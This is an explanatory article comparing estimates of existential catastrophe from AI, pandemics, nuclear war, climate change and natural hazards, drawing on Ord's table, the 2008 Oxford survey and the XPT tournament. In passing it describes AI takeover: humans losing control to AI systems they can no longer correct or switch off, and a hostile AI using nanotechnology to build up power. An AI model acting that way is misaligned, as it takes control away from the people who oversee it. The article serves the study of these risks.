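# How likely is existential catastrophe from AI compared with pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards?

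## What comparative estimates of existential risk measure

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out, or that some event permanently and drastically limits what humanity can become. Several groups have estimated and compared the probabilities of existential catastrophe from the causes researchers discuss most often: artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, and natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. AI usually gets the highest estimate, but whether it does, and by how much, depends partly on which outcome people have in mind.

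In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a documented record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. The rest were experts on the risks. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and nuclear weapons 0.074%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the order was reversed, with nuclear weapons at 4% and AI at 2.13%. These forecasts are consistent because a nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave many alive.

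### Extinction, catastrophe, collapse and disempowerment

Extinction is the death of all humans, but the XPT's organisers also counted any fall in the world population below 5,000. According to a Scientific American article on whether AI could wipe out humanity, a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so a disaster with 4,000 survivors might count as extinction in the XPT without ending humanity. This probably matters little in practice, because few scenarios would leave some survivors but fewer than 5,000. Even the XPT's threshold is hard to reach. According to the same article, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, which is more than 160 times the XPT's limit.

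Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. Its best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) describes outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this in his 2020 book *The Precipice* to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord does not mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for intelligent life that began on Earth. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) treats Ord's wording as essentially equivalent to a later version of Bostrom's.

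Greaves lists existential catastrophes in which people survive:

- A nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns.
- A totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most future people live badly.
- Climate change permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

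Extinction can also occur without an existential catastrophe. If our descendants evolved so far that biologists would class them as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but Greaves does not consider that alone a catastrophe.

All these cases are permanent. Bostrom left out a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity could recover from either. But permanence is hard to establish, even afterwards. Greaves points out that people living shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last. Anyone estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe therefore has to judge both the disaster and the prospects of recovery over a very long time.

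Civilisational collapse is the breakdown of the institutions, production and trade that support a large technological society. It counts as an existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovers. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied forecasters who disagreed about AI, and defined unrecoverable collapse for them as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for a million years. Nobody will check such a forecast in full, but respondents can use the thresholds to understand how severe an outcome they are being asked about.

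Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future, for example to AI systems they can no longer correct or switch off. It need not involve any deaths, so a question about death tolls does not capture it. This omission affects the figures for AI far more than those for asteroids.

"Global catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research on possible causes, cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of the deaths of 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. The XPT's organisers set the threshold at the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That time limit would exclude a famine that killed 1% of people every year for twenty years, because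 the deaths would never reach 10% in any five-year period, even though they would total about 18%.

The table applies these definitions to examples. The death toll for the India–Pakistan war comes from one team of climate modellers. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites both this team and another that expects much less severe effects.

| Event | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Global catastrophe (over 10% dead in five years) | Existential catastrophe |
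|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza as deadly as in 1918 | No | No | No |
| India–Pakistan nuclear war, two billion dead, then recovery | No | Yes | No |
| Pathogen that kills 99.99% of people | No | Yes | Only if the survivors never rebuild |
| Permanent AI takeover without mass death | No | No | Yes |
| Asteroid impact with no survivors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Probabilities for events that can happen only once

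For some hazards, researchers can start with how often the event happens. Bostrom cites an estimate that an asteroid at least one kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. This measured frequency, or base rate, implies a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact in a randomly chosen century. Astronomers have since identified the paths of 95% of asteroids of this size, and ÓhÉigeartaigh, following Ord, puts the chance of such an impact in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. The probability for this century has fallen because people know more about where the asteroids are, not because asteroids have become rarer.

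There is no such count for a takeover by AI, which has never happened and, if permanent, could happen only once. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that researchers must often rely mainly on the subjective judgement of experts for unprecedented developments. The result is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Someone who gives an event a 3% probability considers it as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of 3 red and 97 white balls, but isn't claiming that it occurs in 3% of centuries.

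A subjective probability can be reasonable even if the event turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, given what people knew at the time.

Greaves distinguishes two other meanings of "probability". An evidential probability is the degree to which the available evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. An objective chance is a feature of the situation itself. Greaves suggests that President Kennedy's estimate for all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, "somewhere between one out of three and even", makes sense as an objective chance. Surveys and tournaments collect only subjective probabilities. If respondents reasoned well, their answers may also be a fair guide to what the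 evidence supports, but the answers alone cannot establish that.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against what happens. If they forecast a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days, it should rain on about a hundred of them. For single forecasts, researchers use scoring rules, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the two most relevant. Both use *f*, the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is 2(1 − *f*)², which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The logarithmic score is ln(*f*), which ranges from 0 (perfect) to minus infinity (worst).

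Suppose that Ana puts extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and Ben puts it at 10%. If humanity survives, Ana's Brier score is 0.000002 and Ben's is 0.02, where lower is better. If humanity dies out, Ben's score is better, at 1.62 against Ana's 1.996, but nobody is left to calculate it. Any score that can be calculated therefore favours the lower forecast, and a forecast of zero scores best. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 XPT forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly 0. Under the logarithmic rule, they would score minus infinity if they were wrong, but again nobody would be left to calculate it.

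Humanity's survival to 2100 would also give almost no reason to prefer one forecast to another. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but both groups thought humanity was very likely to avoid it. Their figures imply a 97% and a 99.62% chance of doing so.

Forecasts of a global catastrophe are easier to check because most of humanity could survive one, but the wait is still decades long. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore propose reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict the median forecast of another skilled group and receive a score within days. The XPT's organisers used a version of this for questions about the years after 2030. The method rewards people for predicting opinions, and its designers accept that two groups may agree because they share the same misconceptions.

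### Medians, orders of magnitude and odds

Most published figures summarise many people's answers. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people give 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 30%, the median is 0.5%, but the single 30% answer raises the mean to 6.34%, more than twelve times the median. Either summary can be used, but comparing one group's mean with another group's median is a mistake.

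Ranking risks by their median estimates can also mislead. If three forecasters give AI 1%, 5% and 10%, and give nuclear war, in the same order, 2%, 3% and 11%, the median is 5% for AI and 3% for nuclear war. AI ranks first, even though two of the three forecasters think nuclear war is more likely.

Ord gives AI 1 in 10 and nuclear war 1 in 1,000 over the coming century, a difference of two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. Writers often use the term loosely. Hadshar, for example, describes the superforecasters' extinction figure for AI as roughly an order of magnitude above the one for nuclear weapons, though it is about five times as high by 2100 and three times as high by 2050. Some looseness is fair, given how uncertain the numbers are. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about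 existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. Ord's total for all causes is 1 in 6, which is about 16.7%, or odds of 1 to 5. The difference hardly matters for small probabilities such as 0.1%, which is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. The superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, and most people will find "one in a million" easier to read than a percentage with so many zeros.

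### Where the estimates come from

The simplest source is a table of estimates by a single researcher, and the best known is Ord's. It applies one definition of existential catastrophe and one period, about a century, to both natural and human-made causes. The estimates should at least be consistent with each other, but they reflect only one person's judgement, and Ord offers them only as a guide to the right order of magnitude.

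An expert survey collects answers from many people, usually once and with little discussion. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked specialists in global catastrophic risk about the risks from several causes up to 2100, and reported an estimate of 19% for extinction from all causes combined. Readers can rank the causes in such a survey because the same people judged each one by the same standard.

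Participants in a forecasting tournament spend longer on the questions, explain their reasoning and compete for rewards. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes four months of discussion in the XPT, after which neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that the organisers used the same two thresholds for nuclear weapons as for AI: the death of 10% of humanity, and a fall in population to 5,000. The organisers asked about pathogens in a single survey after the tournament because the institute's funders worried that a public discussion might spread dangerous knowledge. Those forecasts used the same thresholds but did not go through the months of team debate.

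Surveying the same panel repeatedly can show how its members' opinions change. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe one such panel (LEAP), with monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. In mid-2026 its organisers asked for the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI, and of one from any cause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. If each catastrophe has only one cause, a two-thirds share makes AI the largest source of risk, whereas at 30% nuclear war or a pandemic could pose a greater risk.

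Other surveys cover AI alone. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about extinction or an equally bad outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the wording, gave it a probability of at least 10%. For *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 areas of AI risk and put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years above 10% in 18 of them. That survey's threshold for catastrophe was one million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, whereas the XPT's is now more than 800 million deaths. Neither survey can show whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war, because that would require asking the same people the same question about both.

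## How the leading risks changed from the 1990s to 2020

During the Cold War, people who feared for humanity's survival mostly feared nuclear war. In 2008, participants in an Oxford conference considered nanotechnology weapons and AI equally likely to cause extinction, and both far more likely than nuclear war. By 2020, AI alone ranked first, and the best-known table didn't list nanotechnology separately. These rankings come from different people, who considered different outcomes and periods, so a change in rank doesn't always mean that anyone changed their mind.

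### Early estimates, 1996 to 2006

*Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review in Times Higher Education by the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell, reproduces the list of threats from *The End of the World*, the philosopher John Leslie's 1996 book about human extinction. Nuclear war comes first, followed by biological and chemical warfare, the loss of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, pollution and disease. Nanotechnology and computers appear much further down, among the risks that Leslie thought people often failed to recognise. Leslie put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which implies an extinction risk of at least 30% from all causes. Bracewell complained that Leslie had not calculated this total from the separate risks, although actuaries routinely combine several causes of death.

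Leslie (1996) gave a higher figure in *The end is nigh*, published a few weeks before the book. Leslie put the risk from the dangers themselves at about 5% over 500 years, but raised this to 40% because of the "doomsday argument", devised by the cosmologist Brandon Carter. It starts from the fact that roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born were alive at the time. If humanity dies out soon, those people lived at an ordinary point in human history. If it survives for many more centuries, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when they did. According to the argument, we should be reluctant to believe that our position is so unusual, and should therefore take early extinction more seriously.

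Raising the risk of extinction from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds by almost 13, from 1:19 to 2:3. Leslie's population figures, taken at face value, would multiply the odds by 1,000 and raise the risk to 98%, so Leslie gave the argument only a small part of its possible weight. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to apply the argument to humanity's actual situation, because some of the conditions it requires do not hold. Even if the argument works, it affects only the total risk and gives no reason to expect one cause of extinction rather than another.

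Leslie worried more about ordinary computers than about "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything around them. Leslie thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away. Computers already helped to control nuclear weapons, and many AI researchers expected them to overtake humans within a century.

Six years later, Bostrom put nanotechnology first. The 2002 paper lists ways in which intelligent life from Earth could die out suddenly, roughly from most to least probable:

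1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we unknowingly live
4. A badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than humans
5. A genetically engineered pathogen
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. A physics experiment that goes wrong
9. A naturally occurring disease
10. An asteroid or comet impact
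11. Runaway global warming

This nanotechnology was molecular manufacturing, which would build machines atom by atom. Bostrom described robots the size of bacteria that could feed on organic matter and copy themselves until they had destroyed the biosphere. Such robots seemed much easier to design than a defence against them. Regulators would struggle to find anyone making the robots because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would not require rare radioactive materials or large plants. Two states racing to acquire the technology might each see an advantage in striking first.

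Bostrom attached no probabilities to the list and offered it as a basis for discussion. The list covers only extinction, so it understates the role of AI in existential catastrophe. A flawed superintelligence also appears in a separate group of scenarios where an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable. The paper's only overall estimate is a lower bound. Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, but gave no date by which the disaster would have to happen.

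The astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003. *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003) reports its central estimate that today's civilisation has at best an even chance of lasting until 2100. In an interview for Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, Rees explained that the 50% referred to a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. He was correcting the impression given by the book's subtitle, *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, which sounds like a forecast of extinction. Civilisation could recover from many such setbacks, so his figure is not comparable with Leslie's 30% or Bostrom's 25%.

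Rees's estimate is again a personal judgement about all causes together, but Rees also had a view about which were growing. In a newspaper article published with the book, Rees argued that engineered viruses and other new technologies could threaten humanity even more than nuclear weapons. Rees reasoned that only a handful of leaders could start a nuclear war, whereas biotechnology and computing might give millions of people the power to cause a disaster, and it would take only one malicious or careless person to do so.

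In 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed climate change for the British government, and his team had to decide how much weight to give to benefits in the distant future. They thought it unethical to value people less merely because they will live later, but they did allow for the possibility that humanity will no longer exist. They set this at 0.1% a year, or almost 10% over a century. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, leaves the number out because Stern's team did not mean it as an estimate. According to BioEdge's *The end is nigh!*, a 2016 report by two Oxford research groups cited 0.1% a year as a risk of extinction that scientists had suggested. That figure may have come from Stern's review, in which case the report treated an assumption in an economic model as a scientific estimate.

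### The 2008 Oxford survey

None of these works gave a probability for each cause. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) did, using a questionnaire circulated at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. The table gives the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
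|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
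| All causes | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

Nanotechnology weapons and AI tie for the highest extinction risk, but nanotechnology also has a separate row for accidents, so a single figure for each technology could reasonably put nanotechnology slightly ahead. Some rows overlap. The row for all wars includes nuclear wars, and its median is four times the median for nuclear wars alone, so respondents seem to have expected most of the extinction risk from war to come from other weapons. Those may well have included nanotechnology weapons, in which case the same deaths count in two rows.

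Sandberg and Bostrom do not give the number of respondents to this informal poll, and they advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a box empty because they thought the probability was zero, in which case the published medians are too high. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a larger total probability when it is split into parts, and the availability heuristic, the tendency to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. People who choose to attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most of their colleagues are.

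The questionnaire had no rows for climate change or asteroids. Several respondents wrote in climate disasters or a totalitarian world government, but the organisers published no probabilities for these. The survey therefore provides no evidence on whether AI is more dangerous than climate change.

Aird notes that an academic review of existential risk estimates lists the 2008 survey's figures as having no time frame, even though the organisers had asked respondents about disasters before 2100.

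### The 2015 list of twelve risks

Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) wrote *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* for the Global Challenges Foundation, which promotes international cooperation on global risks. They collected existing estimates rather than polling a group, and sought figures for two levels of disaster. An "infinite impact" means roughly the same as existential catastrophe: all human life ends, or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. A disaster reaches the "infinite threshold" if it is bad enough to start a chain of events that could end in an infinite impact.

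Climate change, nuclear war and pandemics each have a 5% chance of reaching the threshold. Their chances of an infinite impact are much lower and differ by up to a factor of 100. Pandemics have the lowest chance because they leave infrastructure and most of the ecosystem intact, so survivors would find it easier to rebuild. The next table gives the infinite-impact figures for selected causes over 100 years, or 200 years for climate change because its effects take so long to develop.

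| Cause | Probability of infinite impact |
|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% |
| Unknown risks | 0.1% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.01% |
| Climate change (200 years) | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.005% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.00013% |
| Global pandemic | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcano | 0.00003% |

AI ranks first only at the middle or top of its range. At 10%, it is 100 times as likely as the next entry, and at 0% it is last. Pamlin and Armstrong explain that the quality of the figures varies enormously, from calculations based on plentiful data for asteroids to "guesstimates by interested experts" for AI, and warn that some could change by orders of magnitude. In a 2014 interview that Aird records, Armstrong had already put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at between a third and a half, well above the published range, and said that the number "fluctuates a lot".

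The estimated risk from nanotechnology had fallen a long way, but it still ranked level with climate change and above nuclear war. It was no longer listed separately in 2020, when Toby Ord put the risk from AI at 10%. Aird points out that Ord included nanotechnology in "other anthropogenic risks", a category for the remaining human-made dangers.

In the years between, more people published estimates, which varied widely. In a 2017 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as extinction. In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what their developers intend, estimated that failure to do this reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, but added, "I made up 10%." On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1% in July 2019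 and the mean was 8%. The philosopher Will MacAskill put the probability of existential catastrophe this century at about 1%.

Not everyone considered nuclear war a minor risk either. Aird includes a 2018 model by David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global disaster. It put the expected loss of humanity's future potential from full-scale nuclear war at about 0.29% a year, or roughly 25% over a century if that rate stays constant. That is far more than Ord's 10% for AI, although the two numbers measure slightly different things. The estimate depends partly on a questionnaire that Denkenberger sent to 31 researchers. Seven replied, including Denkenberger. Anders Sandberg's adaptation of the model gave a lower figure of about 0.051% a year.

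### New evidence or new estimators?

The obvious explanation for the new order, that researchers learned more about each danger, fits nuclear war best. Bostrom writes that well-informed people during the Cold War feared a nuclear war that would end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation. An all-out exchange of tens of thousands of warheads became less likely after the Soviet Union collapsed, as Rees told Vision, although a smaller regional war became more likely. But Leslie thought the danger of accidental war might be higher than ever, and Pamlin and Armstrong report that newer climate models had confirmed earlier warnings about nuclear winter, the severe cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun.

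The changes in the estimates after 2008 are harder to explain this way. The figure for nuclear war fell from 1% in the Oxford survey to 0.005% in the 2015 list, a factor of 200. The 2015 figure should have been higher, because it includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, while the 2008 respondents estimated extinction alone. In 2020, Ord's estimate was 0.1%, 20 times the 2015 figure. The world's nuclear arsenals and the science of nuclear winter did not change nearly enough to justify such swings.

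Estimates for other causes fell just as sharply between 2008 and 2015. The survey's estimates for nanotechnology weapons and natural pandemics were each 500 times the later list's estimates for nanotechnology and pandemics. The difference in method is a better explanation than any discovery, because no discovery made all three dangers hundreds of times less likely. The 2008 respondents wrote down a quick guess for each cause, and people who do that rarely choose a number like 0.005%. The later authors considered each cause separately and asked whether civilisation could recover. For AI, they still had little except experts' guesses, and their estimate for it stayed in whole percentage points.

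Estimates of the risk from AI changed little between 2008 and 2020, even though AI progressed rapidly in those years and a program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016. The 2008 respondents gave AI risk 5%, the range in 2015 was 0–10%, AI researchers gave 5% in 2017, and Ord gave 10% in 2020. AI went from joint first to clear first mainly because the estimates for the other risks fell, rather than because progress raised its own. Progress may still have kept AI's estimate from falling with the rest.

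The people making the estimates changed too. Leslie was a philosopher, Rees an astronomer and Stern an economist, and they had no shared project. From 2008 onwards, the main comparative tables came largely from one Oxford research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg, Bostrom, Armstrong and Ord worked. Of the 23 outside contributors whom Pamlin and Armstrong name, seven held positions at the institute, including Sandberg and Ord. Aird warns that people in this field had often seen each other's estimates and discussed them at length. Three tables with AI first or joint first are therefore much weaker evidence than the same result from three independent groups would be.

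The institute's influence may help to explain why AI stayed at the top, but it can't easily explain why nanotechnology fell, because Bostrom had ranked nanotechnology first in 2002 and researchers from the same circle had organised the survey that put it joint first. The 2017 survey is a partial check on AI's position, since its respondents were AI researchers with no particular tie to Oxford. They rated only the risk from AI, so their answers can support the size of the estimate but not AI's rank among the risks.

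### What the fall of nanotechnology implies

By 2020, nobody had built the self-copying molecular robots that Bostrom described. That is some evidence that they will not arrive soon, but the passage of time alone should have lowered the estimate only slightly. If a 5% risk in 2008 was spread evenly over the years to 2100, twelve years without a catastrophe would reduce it to about 4.4%. For the estimate to fall close to 0.01%, researchers must also have become much more doubtful that the technology is feasible this century, or that it would be so hard to defend against.

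The danger people associated with nanotechnology also changed. Pamlin and Armstrong were concerned mostly that atomic-scale manufacturing could let small groups quickly produce large arsenals, perhaps even nuclear bombs. They only briefly mention machines that consume the environment, as something that "some have conjectured". They point out that advanced nanotechnology would give a hostile AI more tools for building up its power. Anyone who expects AI to invent these tools first may now count the resulting catastrophe under AI, so part of the probability once assigned to nanotechnology may now be included in estimates of AI risk.

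Whatever the reasons, informed people ranked nanotechnology first in 2008, and a dozen years later their successors hardly discussed it. No disaster had occurred, and nobody had shown that the original argument was wrong. The 2008 case for AI as a leading risk had the same weaknesses. It concerned a technology that did not yet exist, there were no past events to draw on, and a fairly small group of people had developed the argument. Readers therefore had no good reason to trust the survey's first place for AI more than its first place for nanotechnology.

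AI has since become easier to study. Researchers can test real systems and revise their estimates if the results surprise them, which was impossible with nanotechnology's hypothetical robots. This makes AI's place in the rankings less fragile than nanotechnology's was, although working AI systems do not by themselves show that a catastrophe is likely. This history is a reason to give little weight to which risk comes first in any single table, and more to a ranking that unconnected groups reach using different methods.

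The mistake may instead lie in the later tables, if researchers stopped worrying about nanotechnology too soon. Its absence from those tables does not mean that its probability is low. Ord put "other anthropogenic risks" at about 1 in 50, 20 times his figure for nuclear war. If nanotechnology made up a twentieth of that category, it would be as great a risk as nuclear war.

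## Toby Ord's table and the objections to it

Table 6.1 of *The Precipice* gives Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from each cause within the next 100 years. Ord explained most of the figures in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview released the week the book came out.

| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years | Percentage |
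|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
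| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |
| **All causes** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

"Anthropogenic" means human-made, and "unaligned" AI has goals that conflict with human values. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) says the "other" row covers permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Ord doesn't count natural pandemics as a natural risk, because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases arise and spread.

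Ord means the numbers only as a guide to the right order of magnitude, and he writes in the caption that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That margin gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI, 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics, and 0.03% to 0.3% for nuclear war. AI therefore remains a much greater risk than nuclear war or climate change, but engineered pandemics could be a greater risk than AI.

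Ord's estimates date a catastrophe from the moment humanity loses its potential, which may come long before the worst effects. If warming passed a point of no return in 2090, the catastrophe would be dated to that year even if civilisation did not collapse until 2250. The estimates also allow for what people will do about the risks. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the total risk would be about 1 in 3 if the world went on mostly ignoring the dangers. He expects near misses and clearer evidence of danger to prompt a response that will roughly halve that figure.

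### How Ord reached the figures

Ord separates the scientific figures in the book's chapters from the personal estimates in the table. Astronomers, for instance, put the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 1.5 million. Tracking asteroids has cut the chance for the coming century to at most a hundredth of that. But nobody knows how likely humanity is to survive such an impact, so even this entry depends on judgement. Humanity's survival through some 2,000 centuries sets an upper limit on the total risk from natural hazards.

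For AI, Ord multiplied two probabilities in the interview:

- There is a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century.
- If they do, there is a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future.

The product is 10%. Ord took the 50% from the typical view of AI experts and from surveys of the public, and it also matched his own knowledge of the field. The 20% has weaker support. Ord argues that humans control the Earth's future because of their intelligence and ability to cooperate, so creating something more intelligent puts that control at risk. He adds that the people trying to align AI with human values are finding it extremely difficult. These are reasons for concern, but they don't justify the specific figure of 20%. Ord described anything between 5% and 95% as a reasonable chance of losing control, which would put the total between 2.5%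 and 47.5%. He also said that he was not claiming AI would cause extinction, since an AI in control might keep humans alive for its own purposes.

Ord offered no such multiplication for engineered pandemics, which he considers more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones. His main reason is that a weapons programme or a cult might design a disease to kill as many people as possible, whereas natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host helps them only in some circumstances. An army would have more resources than a cult, but a cult might actually want everyone dead. Ord thinks little of the risk comes from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more infectious or deadly to study them, because the results still resemble the wild versions. These arguments support a higher figure for engineered pandemics than for natural ones, but they are as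 consistent with 1 in 300 as with Ord's 1 in 30.

The figures for nuclear war and climate change reflect doubts about whether scientists have ruled out the worst cases. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord says he did not rate nuclear war higher partly because scientists knew of no way a war with current arsenals would cause extinction, and there was no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. He had expected to show that climate change could hardly be an existential risk, but found this harder than he had thought. A paper in *Nature* had ruled out a runaway greenhouse effect that evaporates the oceans, whatever the level of emissions. Scientists were less sure they could rule out a "moist greenhouse", which might add something like 40°C.

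To estimate the unforeseen risks, Ord looked at how recently people had discovered the known ones. Someone asked 50 or 100 years ago to name the greatest dangers of the coming century would probably have missed most of those that now seem largest. This is a reason not to put the figure very low. When the interviewers asked why it wasn't higher, Ord admitted he had less of a defence.

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, noticed that Ord's estimates tend to be higher for less precedented events. Ord agreed that the connection was strong, mainly because a long record of past events can confirm that a danger is rare. He treats the 10% for AI as an average over a wide range of possible values, and expects the largest and most uncertain estimates to change most as evidence arrives. AI therefore ranks first partly because people could rule out so little in 2020.

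### What the total depends on

If the causes are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. Leaving out impacts and stellar explosions, which are too small to matter, this is

0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.822.

The total risk is then 17.8%, or about 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. Adding up the rows gives 19%, which is slightly too high because it counts some cases twice. In reality, the causes are connected. Ord thinks that wars between great powers effectively contribute more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century. That is at least ten times his entry for nuclear war, so much of their effect must come through other rows.

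AI accounts for about 53% of the sum and engineered pandemics for 18%. Another 28% comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, which cover dangers that Ord either cannot name or groups together. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and every natural hazard make up the remaining 2%, and doubling these smaller risks would raise the total by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Removing AI would roughly halve the total, to 8.7%, and removing the "unforeseen" and "other" rows would reduce it to 13.3%.

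Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an estimate of 2% for AI would not be very different from his 10%, given how much depends on judgement. This is fair enough for the total, which would still be 10.5%. But AI would drop from first place to below engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, tied with the "other" row. An existential catastrophe from AI would still be 20 times as likely as one from nuclear war.

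### Revisions from 2024 to 2026

In his 2024 talk, Ord reviewed the four best-known risks and concluded that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and some changes had raised the risks from pandemics and AI while others had lowered them.

Climate risk fell for two reasons. The world was no longer following the highest of the standard emissions scenarios and was heading for somewhere between the two lowest. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The older range had left about a 1 in 6 chance of more than 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from such cases. Ord points out that the first change came partly from human action, whereas the second showed that the danger had been smaller all along.

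Nuclear risk rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, which brought nuclear powers closer to war than Ord had thought likely when writing the book. The last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in February 2026. Ord expected stockpiles to grow, which would weaken one of his reasons for the original low figure. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn from the field.

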